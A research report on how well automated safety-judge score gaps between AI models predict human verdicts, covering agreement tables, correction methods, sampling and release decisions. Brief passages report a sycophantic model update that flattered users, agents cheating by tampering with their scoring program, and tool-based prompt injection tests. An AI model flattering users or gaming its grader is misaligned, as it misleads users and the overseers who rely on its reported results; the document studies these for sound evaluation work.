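In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published an agreement table for single items. They trained a classifier that scores the risk of an image, request or answer from 0 to 100. Five annotators then compared 600 pairs of items, choosing the riskier item in each pair or declaring a tie. The last three columns are derived from the published figures.

| Gap in risk score | People chose the same item | People declared a tie | People chose the other item | Agreement without ties |
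|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% | 55% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% | 73% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 92% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 93% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 97% |

Agreement is near 50% for the smallest gaps and rises as the gap grows. These thresholds apply to pairs of answers, not whole models. A model's score averages hundreds of answers, so a five-point gap between two models is much stronger evidence than the same gap between two answers.

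*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that work with both images and text, does compare whole models. Three language models graded the outputs, and the ranking from their average scores matched the human ranking exactly. This is encouraging evidence that the judges can rank models as people do, but because the two rankings never disagreed, the study can't show how small a score gap must be before they start to differ.

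Outside safety, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, estimated how human preference changes with the gap between two models' scores. In their test, models write as someone in a particular setting between 1831 and 1930 might have. For the harder questions, an automated judge estimates how well each answer fits its setting, on a scale from 0 to 1. Six readers compared 90 pairs of answers, with two readers for each pair. The researchers fitted a curve to the readers' choices and applied it to all 78 pairings of 13 models. For a gap of 0.1, the curve predicted that readers would prefer the higher-scoring model's answers about 55% of the time. The 95% interval excluded 50% once the gap reached 0.11.

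This took only 180 human verdicts, but the curve used just the size of the gap and the midpoint between the two scores. If the judge overrated one model's style, that model's undeserved lead would count like any other. The 0.11 therefore accounts for random error but not for bias towards particular models, and such bias can reverse a small gap in safety scores.

### Fixing the score and the human reference

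A team has to define both the score and the human reference before it collects any data. Defining the score includes choosing the judge, its exact instructions, the threshold and a rule for ambiguous answers. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, a model's rank on one set of harmful requests varied by 7.4 places on average, depending on how the researchers counted answers that a GPT judge had labeled ambiguous. On another set, where ambiguous answers were rare, ranks varied by less than one place.

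For the human reference, three trained raters might judge each answer against the developer's written policy, and the majority would decide whether it is harmful. The model with the smaller share of harmful answers would count as safer.

The raters need to judge safety, not say which answer they prefer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) collected both kinds of judgement on medical answers. GPT-OSS 120B had a much higher preference score than Pixtral Large (0.82 against 0.15), but it received failing marks for harmlessness slightly more often (18.0% against 15.7%). GPT-OSS also had the better average mark for harmlessness, so which model looks safer depends on whether failing marks or averages are compared. The comparison is rough because the two models didn't answer exactly the same questions.

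Even a question about harm needs precise wording. In *Just a strange pic*, about a quarter of the raters changed their average rating by more than half a point when asked about harm to others instead of harm to themselves.

The team should also decide in advance what to do when raters disagree. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, two annotators disagreed about 143 of 525 answers. The rate of harm was 17.5% without those answers and 23.6% when another rater settled the disputes. A model that gives many borderline answers could therefore look safer if the team drops disputed answers than if another rater settles them.

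### Choosing models and prompts

The pairs in the table should resemble the choices it will inform. A developer checking updates to its own model needs pairs of successive versions, while a company choosing a supplier needs pairs of unrelated models. With BLEU, for example, people agreed with the same two-point gap on about 90% of one kind of pair and 55% of the other. The team should also include models that failed its automated test, or it will miss the cases in which people would have overruled the judge.

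Most human comparisons should be between models with similar scores, as Deutsch and colleagues recommend for summarization. Underwood and colleagues likewise included extra pairs with small gaps. These extra pairs don't distort an agreement table, because each entry covers only gaps of one size, but they would lower the overall accuracy, which combines gaps of all sizes.

The prompts should come from the test that the developer uses. The judge can grade the answers to all of them even if people grade only a random sample. When Deutsch and colleagues scored summarization systems on all 11,490 test documents instead of the 100 that people had rated, the confidence intervals for the correlations narrowed by an average of 51% in one collection and 16% in the other.

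If people and the judge grade the same answers, any disagreement comes from the grading. Using answers from separate runs adds disagreement caused by randomness in the models' output. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used separate runs, so its results include both kinds of disagreement. Grading the same answers is better for finding out what is wrong with a judge, but a developer who wants to know whether a published score predicts people's verdict on new answers needs separate runs.

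### Collecting blind verdicts

Raters should not know which model wrote an answer or how the judge graded it. In the human evaluation for OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), raters saw two answers to each prompt side by side, in random order and without the models' names. They first rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3, and ranked helpfulness separately. Raters could therefore mark both answers as unsafe, which they could not have done if they had only been asked to pick the better one.

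The same raters should grade both models' answers to a prompt. The four *DisaBench* annotators' median harm ratings for prompts ranged from 2 to 4, but the annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. If a strict rater grades only model A and a lenient one only model B, A will look more harmful just because its rater was stricter. Most of that difference cancels out when both raters grade both models.

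Maple and colleagues found that answers to jailbreak attempts are harder for both trained annotators and automated judges to assess, particularly when the text is encoded or takes the form of a story. For these answers, a team could give raters a decoded copy and more time, and record any that the raters still can't classify.

### From verdicts to a curve

The team then calculates the score gap for each pair and checks whether people chose the model with the better score. It groups the pairs by gap size and counts the agreements in each group. The invented results below are for 20 models, which form 190 pairs.

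| Score gap (points) | Average gap | Pairs | People chose the same model | Agreement | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.5 | 38 | 22 | 58% | 57% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 38 | 26 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 38 | 30 | 79% | 78% |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | 38 | 33 | 87% | 87% |
| Over 6 | 9 | 38 | 35 | 92% | 93% |

The curve has the form suggested earlier for translation metrics:

f(d) = ½ + (c − ½) × (1 − e^(−d/b))

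Here d is the gap, c is the ceiling, and b controls how quickly the curve rises from 50% towards c. With c = 0.95 and b = 3, the curve gives 72% agreement at a gap of two points and 90% at 6.6 points. With so few pairs, the team should fit the curve to the individual pairs, because the results for each group depend on where the group boundaries fall.

If the 190 pairs were independent, the 79% agreement in the middle group would have a 95% interval from about 66% to 92%. The real uncertainty is greater because each of the 20 models appears in 19 pairs. If the judge mistakes one model's usual refusal for harm, that mistake can affect all 19. To allow for this, the team can redraw the models at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and refit the curve each time. Models from one developer may behave similarly, so the team should also try redrawing whole developers.

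Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a small set of models can be misleading. With seven models, two measures of safety seemed to conflict, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, and leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39. For a different correlation, of 0.72, they resampled whole developers and got a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

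A final check is to leave out all the models from one developer, fit the curve to the rest and predict how often people will agree with the score on pairs that include the omitted models. If the curve predicts 85% agreement but people agree with the score on only 65% of those pairs, the table may be unreliable for a new developer's models. Repeating this for each developer would show whether one developer's models cause most of the errors.

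### How many models would it take?

The translation table used 6,530 pairs of systems. A set of n models forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 115 models would give about that many.

| Models | Pairs | Pairs that include any one model | Most pairs with no model in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 25 |
| 115 | 6,555 | 114 | 57 |

Even 115 models would provide less information than the translation data. Kocmi and colleagues had 6,752 systems, so each appeared in only about two pairs on average, and they could put 300 pairs in each group. With 30 pairs and 80% agreement, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30), or about 7 percentage points, before allowing for overlap between pairs, so a group that size could hardly distinguish 70% agreement from 90%.

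Typical studies are much smaller. In *The LALA Benchmark*, people and an automated judge called Sol put 132 of 136 pairs of models in the same order (97.1%). No model moved by more than two places, so all four disagreements involved models close together in the rankings. That is an excellent result for the judge, but four disagreements are too few to plot a curve of agreement against score gap.

The human grading would also be expensive. To detect a gap between 6% and 4%, people need to grade about 1,900 answers from each model. For 20 models, that is 38,000 answers, or 114,000 ratings with three raters per answer. For 115 models, it is about 656,000 ratings.

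Careful sampling could reduce the number of human labels needed. When Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on 1,040 answers, the judges disagreed on only 112, including 39 of the 48 that the human rater had labelled harmful. A team could send every disputed answer to three raters and only a random sample of the others, then give the sampled answers more weight in the average. But a developer who needs to compare just two models may do better to use the labels on those two.

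Developers can also produce more models cheaply by saving several versions during training or changing a model's safety instructions. These extra models would make a table for successive versions affordable, but they would not help much with a table for unrelated models, because dozens of versions of one model may all share the same quirks.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows which conditions have the most effect on the threshold. Suppose the true gap between two models, as unlimited human grading would measure it, follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. In about two-thirds of pairs, the true gap is then smaller than τ. The judge's score gap is

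score gap = k × true gap + bias + sampling error

The multiplier k is the factor by which the judge shrinks true gaps, like TPR − FPR in an earlier section. The bias varies from pair to pair with standard deviation ω, and the sampling error has standard deviation σ. Their combined variance is s² = ω² + σ².

When the score gap is d, the expected true gap is kτ²d ÷ (k²τ² + s²), and its standard deviation is τs ÷ √(k²τ² + s²). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that the true gap has the same direction as the score gap:

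agreement at gap d = Φ(kτd ÷ (s × √(k²τ² + s²)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.28) is 90%. The table uses k = 0.8 throughout. All values except the shares are in percentage points.

| Models compared | τ | ω | σ | Agreement at a two-point gap | Gap for 90% agreement | Pairs with a gap that wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 4 | 2 | 1 | 77% | 3.5 | 37% |
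| Varied, unlimited prompts | 4 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 3.0 | 42% |
| Similar | 1 | 2 | 1 | 62% | 8.5 | 0.03% |
| Similar, with little bias | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 85% | 2.5 | 7% |

In the earlier example, 1,000 prompts per model gave a sampling error of about one point. Unlimited prompts would lower the threshold only from 3.5 to 3.0 points, because more prompts don't reduce the bias.

The spread of the true gaps matters much more. A gap of 3.5 points gives 90% agreement among the varied models but only 70% among the similar ones, although the judge makes errors of the same size in both cases. When true gaps are usually around one point, a score gap of 3.5 points probably comes more from bias than from a real difference. Among the similar models, agreement reaches 90% only at 8.5 points, and about one pair in 3,000 has a gap that wide.

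The last row is the most favorable case for developers. Two versions of one model may differ little in safety, but if they refuse and answer in much the same style, the judge's bias may be almost the same for both. With ω at 0.5, a gap of 2.5 points is enough. A threshold for varied models could therefore be too strict or too lenient for successive versions, depending on whether the difference in bias shrinks along with the true gaps.

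Noise in the human verdicts would make the thresholds in a real table higher. If people grade 500 answers per model, the gap between the models in the human grades has a standard error of about 1.4 points in the earlier example. If this error is independent of the judge's, measured agreement for the varied models reaches 90% at a gap of about 4.1 points instead of 3.5. This increase comes from uncertainty in the human grades and doesn't mean the judge is worse.

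The illustration is too optimistic about judges when gaps are large. Its agreement approaches 100% as the gap grows, while agreement with BLEU levelled off at about 89%. A safety judge that scores a few models very inaccurately could have a similar ceiling. Developers can therefore use the illustration to decide what to measure, but should not take a threshold from it.

### When does a table expire?

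An agreement table applies only to the judge, prompts, human reference and population of models it was built with. Changing any of these can make the table wrong, but not every change requires the team to start again.

| What changes | What the team must redo |
|---|---|
| The judge, its instructions or its threshold | Regrade the stored answers automatically and refit the curve |
| The prompts | Collect new answers and new human verdicts |
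| The kind of models compared | Collect human verdicts on models of the new kind |
| The raters' policy | Have people regrade the stored answers |

A new judge is the easiest change to deal with, provided the team has kept the answers and the human verdicts. The change may be as small as rewording the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm and ran each on the same answers from six models. The gap between DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 points. GLM-5 scored 7.2 points worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one wording and 1.8 points better with another. Someone who looked these gaps up in a single agreement table could reach very different conclusions about the same answers, depending on the wording.

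Changing the judge sometimes makes less difference. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which introduces a Bengali safety test, graded 15,822 answers with a Claude model and again with a Gemini model. The overall harm rates were 53.6% and 50.0%, and the two rankings of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. In *The LALA Benchmark*, by contrast, Sol's ranking correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking, and a second judge's ranking correlated at 0.82. Even an identical ranking would not justify keeping the old table, because the new judge may produce wider or narrower gaps between scores.

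New prompts can change which model is safer, so human verdicts collected on the old prompts no longer apply. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models that use software tools. They placed the same malicious instruction either in a tool's output or in its description. Changing the placement reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. The test checked automatically whether the attack had worked, so the reversals came from the models' different weaknesses and not from judges' mistakes.

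The population of models changes whenever developers release new ones. To check whether the table still holds, the team can have people grade a few new pairs after each major release and compare their agreement with the table's prediction. Thirty pairs would reveal only a large drop in agreement, for the same reason that 30 pairs are too few for a group in the table.

### Separate tables for categories and severity

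Zhang's results suggest that how likely people are to agree with a two-point gap depends on the kind of harm behind it, which a single table for all harms would miss. Changing the judge's instructions moved the measured rate of harm by up to 39.6 points for copyright, but by no more than 5.4 points for any other category. It made no difference for harassment, because the judge found no harmful answers under any wording. A gap that comes mostly from copyright should therefore inspire less confidence than one of the same size that comes from cyberattacks. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found similar variation in how often judges agreed with people, with self-harm among the hardest subjects.

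Separate tables would need much more data. If a developer splits 500 prompts evenly among 12 categories, each has about 42. At harm rates of 6% and 4%, the standard error of the gap is almost five points. With the other values for varied models unchanged, the gap needed for 90% agreement in one category rises above 12 points. A compromise, which statisticians call partial pooling, is to fit one curve for all the categories and let each category depart from it only as far as its own data justify.

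People also agree less about which answer is more harmful when the difference in severity is small. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports human ratings of harm for eight model releases on a five-point scale. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful", and almost never placed the same answer at opposite ends of the scale. In the *SafeAtlas-VL* comparisons, annotators chose the item labelled riskier 61.8% of the time when the two labels were one level apart, and 80.2% of the time when they were at least two levels apart.

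A table that counts only serious harm would therefore have a steadier human reference than one that counts mild harm too. But serious harm is rarer. Telling apart harm rates of 0.6% and 0.4% takes about 19,500 prompts per model, so people would have to grade about 390,000 answers for 20 models. A developer could probably build a table for common, moderate harms long before one for the harms that worry it most.

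## Can a small set of human labels do the work of the table?

A developer that needs to compare only two models can skip the table and have people label a random sample of both models' answers. The judge grades all the answers, and the developer uses the human labels to correct the gap between the judge's scores for the two models. This can save a good share of the human work when harm is fairly common and the judge is accurate, but it saves very little when harm is rare.

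### Correcting each model's score

The oldest method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. It rearranges the formula for a judge's expected score to give the true rate of harm:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Take the earlier case of a reversed gap, with true rates of 6% for A and 4% for B, a TPR of 90% for both, and FPRs of 2% for A and 6% for B. The correction repairs the gap only if it uses each model's own error rates:

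| Error rates used | Model A | Model B | Gap, A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the judge's raw scores) | 7.3% | 9.4% | −2.1 |
| Each model's own | (7.28 − 2) ÷ 88 = 6.0% | (9.36 − 6) ÷ 84 = 4.0% | +2.0 |
| A's rates for both | 6.0% | (9.36 − 2) ÷ 88 = 8.4% | −2.4 |

Using one set of error rates for both models is tempting because it halves the labelling. But the FPR then cancels when the developer subtracts the two corrected rates, which leaves

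corrected gap = observed gap ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For any judge better than guessing, the divisor lies between 0 and 1, so the correction widens the gap and can never change which model is ahead. If the judge's bias has put the wrong model ahead, the correction makes the error larger.

Fiedler reports a case in which correcting a judge's scores made the error larger. Gemma 3's true lead on the biology questions was 4.8 points, but one judge's scores put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful. It was so wide because the correction divides by the judge's J, which was near zero for Gemma.

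Correcting even a good judge's scores takes many human labels. If people label 100 harmless answers from each model in the table to measure the judge's two false positive rates, the sampling error in those rates alone gives the corrected gap a standard error of about 3.1 points, more than the true gap of two. With 1,000 from each, the standard error is still about one point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a rule for dividing the labels between harmless and harmful answers to make the confidence interval as short as possible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, under constraints.

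The correction can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. One of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below the FPR, so two very safe models could both score zero even if their true rates differed.

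If a judge flags nothing, correcting its score can't recover the defects it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge reported no defects but people confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was still zero or less.

### Estimating the gap directly

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids dividing by the judge's quality. It starts from the gap that people find in the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the draw. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied it to the difference between two systems that answer the same inputs. In the terms used here, their estimate is

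estimated gap = human gap on labelled prompts + λ × (judge's gap on unlabelled prompts − judge's gap on labelled prompts)

The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores count. Suppose people find A 1.6 points more harmful than B on the labelled prompts. The judge rates A 2.5 points less harmful than B on the same prompts, and 2.1 points less harmful on a much larger unlabelled set. By the judge's measure, the labelled prompts happened to favour A by 0.4 points. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.6 + (−2.1 + 2.5), or 2.0 points. The estimate correctly shows A as more harmful, even though the judge rated it less harmful.

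If the labelled and unlabelled prompts are random samples from the same test, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The judge's expected gap is the same in both samples, so the difference between its two gaps averages zero. This holds only for labels on these two models. It fails if the labels are for an earlier version, or for answers that someone picked because they looked suspicious.

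Gao and colleagues also derive the best λ, which depends on how closely the judge follows people from prompt to prompt. With that λ, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (σ² ÷ L) × [1 − ρ² × U ÷ (L + U)]

Here L is the number of labelled prompts, U is the number of unlabelled prompts, and σ² is the variance of the difference between the human labels for the two answers to a single prompt. ρ is the correlation between that difference and the judge's. Human labels alone give a variance of σ² ÷ L, so the bracket is the judge's whole contribution.

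When unlabelled answers are plentiful, U ÷ (L + U) is close to 1, and the share of labels saved is about ρ². A correlation (ρ) of 0.6 therefore saves about 36% of the labels. In the earlier paired example, the developer would need human labels on about 500 prompts instead of 780 to detect a gap between 6% and 4%. If the test had only as many unlabelled prompts as labelled ones, the variance would fall by 18% instead of 36%.

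Errors on single answers therefore matter again. A judge that ranks models well only because its mistakes average out saves few labels under PPI. Gao and colleagues ranked translation metrics by how many labels each would save, and the order was much closer to rankings based on single texts than to rankings based on whole systems. Even a judge whose scores tend to run opposite to people's can save labels, since ρ² is the same for either sign of ρ and λ can be negative.

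### Tests on translation data

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems and human scores for more than 1,000 texts. They treated the gap over all the texts as the true gap. Then they repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 without, and checked how well each method estimated that gap.

Combining the metric's scores with human scores detected real differences more often than using human scores alone. The metric by itself sometimes did worse than people, even though it graded many more texts, because it was biased on some pairs of systems. One judge built on a language model gave very narrow 95% intervals that contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. When PPI combined the same judge's scores with human scores, the intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those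 from human scores alone.

Giving both systems the same texts helped too. When the systems were given separate texts, the variance of the combined estimate was 11% to 167% higher on average, depending on the dataset.

In simulations with few labels, the standard z-test for the combined estimate gave too many false positives, while a permutation test was more reliable. The choice of test could matter more for safety, where the difference between the two models' human labels is zero on most prompts and one or minus one on a few. Gao and colleagues tested only translation and did not model disagreement among raters.

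PPI can still misestimate a gap when the judge is very weak. In Fiedler's biology data, it put the right model ahead but estimated the gap at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval excluded the true value. An unbiased method is right on average over many samples, but any one set of labels can be unrepresentative.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades. The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts and labels on a random sample of answers.

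A model's accuracy in a safety test is its share of safe answers, so the limit applies whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model gives harmful answers. The table shows the result for a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers, assuming unlimited unlabelled answers and two models that fail at the same rate on unrelated prompts.

| True rate of harm | Judge's FPR | Answers graded correctly | Does the limit apply? | Labels saved (ρ²) |
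|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 97.6% | no | 61% |
| 5% | 10% | 90.0% | yes | 25% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 98.0% | yes | 16% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 98.0% | yes | 2% |

The judge in the third and fourth rows is as good as the one in the first. It saves a smaller share of labels because false alarms outnumber the harmful answers it catches, so its flags are a poor guide to where the harm is. As models become safer, a judge has to become more accurate just to save the same share of labels.

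In experiments with knowledge questions and chat answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible savings were often well below half. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings exceeded half only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities did somewhat better. The limit allows larger savings where grading is much easier than the task itself, or where a developer can train a specialised judge.

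Dorner and colleagues also calculated how far a judge's raw scores can mislead. If a judge is right about a share r of each model's answers, its score for each model can be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. Two models are therefore certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). That is ten points at 95% agreement and two points at 99%. Real judges usually do better than this worst case, but agreement alone can't rule it out.

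### Checking a harm rate against a limit

Most published work that applies such corrections to harm estimates one rate instead of comparing two models. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. It converts the limit into the score the judge would be expected to give at that rate. The model passes only if its score is below that value by a margin, which grows when there are few human labels to measure the judge's errors.

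The experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and the SafeRLHF dataset, using answers from the older model Alpaca-7B for the last. When the judge was reliable, the method was more likely than a test using only the human labels to certify a model that met the limit, but that test could do better when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) usually did better than both.

Feng and colleagues give a formula for when the judge is worth using. For a model close to the limit, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% strengthens the test when the limit is 5% but weakens it when the limit is 0.5%. At the lower limit, uncertainty about the judge's false alarms outweighs the information its extra verdicts add. The method also relies on approximations that they say may lose precision when failures are rare.

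### Finding rare harms

Random labelling wastes most of its effort when harm is rare. If 0.4% of a model's answers are harmful, 1,000 random labels will find about four. A developer can find more by labelling a larger share of the answers that the judge flags, then weighting each group by its share of all answers. Suppose a model gives 50,000 answers and people label 1,000 of them:

| Group | Answers | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful answers |
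|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 49,000 | 500 | 1 | 98 |

The weighted estimate is 198 harmful answers, or 0.4%. Without weights, the estimate would be 5.1%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, shows the effect in real data. The survey deliberately oversampled add-ons that contained scripts, which made up 40% of the sample but 11.5% of the population. Weighting lowered the estimated rate of flaws from 38.7% to 27.3%.

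The estimate is least reliable for answers that the judge did not flag. In the invented example, people labelled 500 of these answers, and the one they found harmful accounts for half of the estimate. If they had found none, the unflagged group could still contain about 290 harmful answers (the upper 95% limit). A small set of labels can show how often the judge raises false alarms, but measuring how much harm it misses takes many more.

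A judge that gives a graded score allows finer groups. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to use such scores on human preferences and on whether cited evidence supported an answer. Sorting answers into ten groups by score and labelling the same share of each gave most of the benefit. After that, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

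Labelling some groups more heavily than others was riskier. One rule gave more labels to groups whose scores implied more uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, its effect on the error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top group were almost 1, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, but people rejected 23% of its answers. A safety judge that gives confident but wrong scores for one kind of harm could mislead a developer in the same way.

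Liu and colleagues also found that estimating each system's score more accurately did not always make it easier to pick the best one, because that choice depends on the errors in the estimated differences between systems. A developer comparing two models could therefore group prompts by the judge's verdicts on both models and concentrate human labeling on those where the judge flagged only one, while still sampling the rest.

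Other papers combine these ideas for continuous monitoring. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) samples risky content more heavily to make daily estimates, and warns that scores concentrated on a few items can make the sample less informative. A language model supplies the labels, so its errors remain in the estimates. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) weights items within score groups, which gives some protection when the scores are unreliable.

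A related method, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights the results to estimate how often the original would give harmful answers. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but an automated judge still decides which ones are harmful.

### Labels or a table?

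Human labels can estimate the gap people would see in safety between the two models being compared, whereas an agreement table describes past pairs of models. Labels can also reveal that the automated judge is biased against one of the two models, which a table cannot do.

| | Agreement table | Labels on the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Human-graded answers at the start | about 38,000, for 20 models | about 3,800, fewer with a good judge |
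| Next pair of models | no new labels if the pair resembles those in the table | new labels for each new model |
| New judge | regrade the stored answers and refit the curve | regrade the stored answers and recalculate |
| Result | chance that people agree with the score | size and direction of the human gap, with an interval |

The starting figures assume a gap between 6% and 4% and separate samples for each model. Under those assumptions, building a table takes as much work as making ten comparisons by labelling. A developer that tests a new version every week might save that much work within a few months, provided its models stay similar enough for the table to remain valid. A developer that makes only two or three important comparisons a year would do better to label each time.

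The table also helps least with small gaps. If it gives a 72% chance that people would agree with a two-point gap, a developer that wants more certainty has to collect labels anyway. If the developer keeps those labels and uses the same prompts and rater instructions for every comparison, each one adds models to a future table.

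## How should score gaps enter a decision to release a model?

A developer can justify releasing a new model if it is likely enough to be no worse than the old one, given how harmful a mistake would be. A score gap helps the developer estimate that likelihood. In practice, developers compare a new model's scores with an older model's, and their staff judge how much the differences matter.

### How developers use gaps now

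*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that safety evaluations help Anthropic decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to release with it. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, a similar document for a smaller model, report safety results as percentage changes from an earlier model, with improvements in green and regressions in red. The colour depends only on the direction of the change, not its size, and one change in the 3.1 Pro card is just −0.08%. If a harm rate near 5% changed by 0.08 percentage points, a developer using a separate sample of prompts for each model would need more than a million prompts per model to detect it.

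People therefore have to decide which losses matter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says that the company expects automated results to vary, so its staff review the flagged answers for egregious or dangerous material. They found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious.

A review like this can catch false alarms, but not harm that the judge missed. It can also favour the new model if reviewers read only that model's flagged answers. Suppose a judge flags 40 of the old model's answers and 60 of the new one's, and reviewers dismiss 45 of the 60 as false alarms. The remaining 15 seem few beside the old model's 40. But if three-quarters of the old model's flags were also false, it has only 10 harmful answers to the new model's 15, and the new model is still worse. Reviewers should read both models' flagged answers without knowing which model wrote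 them.

MLCommons converts its AILuminate scores into grades. A model earns "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as a reference system, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If the reference system answers unsafely 5% of the time, "Good" covers rates from 2.5% to 7.5%, so models with rates of 4% and 6% get the same grade. Wide bands hide some real differences, but they stop buyers from choosing a model because of a gap that people might not see.

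The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires less testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and those who do can skip some steps for such a model, including independent outside evaluation. The model's scores on quick tests of dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause serious harm.

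The Code does not define "negligible" as a number. If a developer took it to mean within the test's statistical error, larger gaps would count as negligible on smaller, noisier tests.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the update's scores looked good, although some testers had doubts. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made the decision.

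Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and completed the rollout on 25 April. It began withdrawing the update three days later and afterwards described the launch as "the wrong call". A wider gap on the existing tests would not have helped, because none of them measured the behaviour that had changed.

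People also disagreed about the update, which the users preferred but some experts distrusted. A developer who relied on "human agreement" would still have had to choose whose judgement to trust. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, may have contributed to the disagreement. If so, the user trial partly repeated the bias that had shaped the model.

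OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. But testers also raise false alarms. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and noted that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky" because odd behaviour is common and hard to pin down.

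### Which gaps can a public comparison support?

Companies that buy AI models often have only published scores to compare models from different developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

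GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These figures come from 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one and never in the others has a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between Astra and Fable, or between Fable and Neon.

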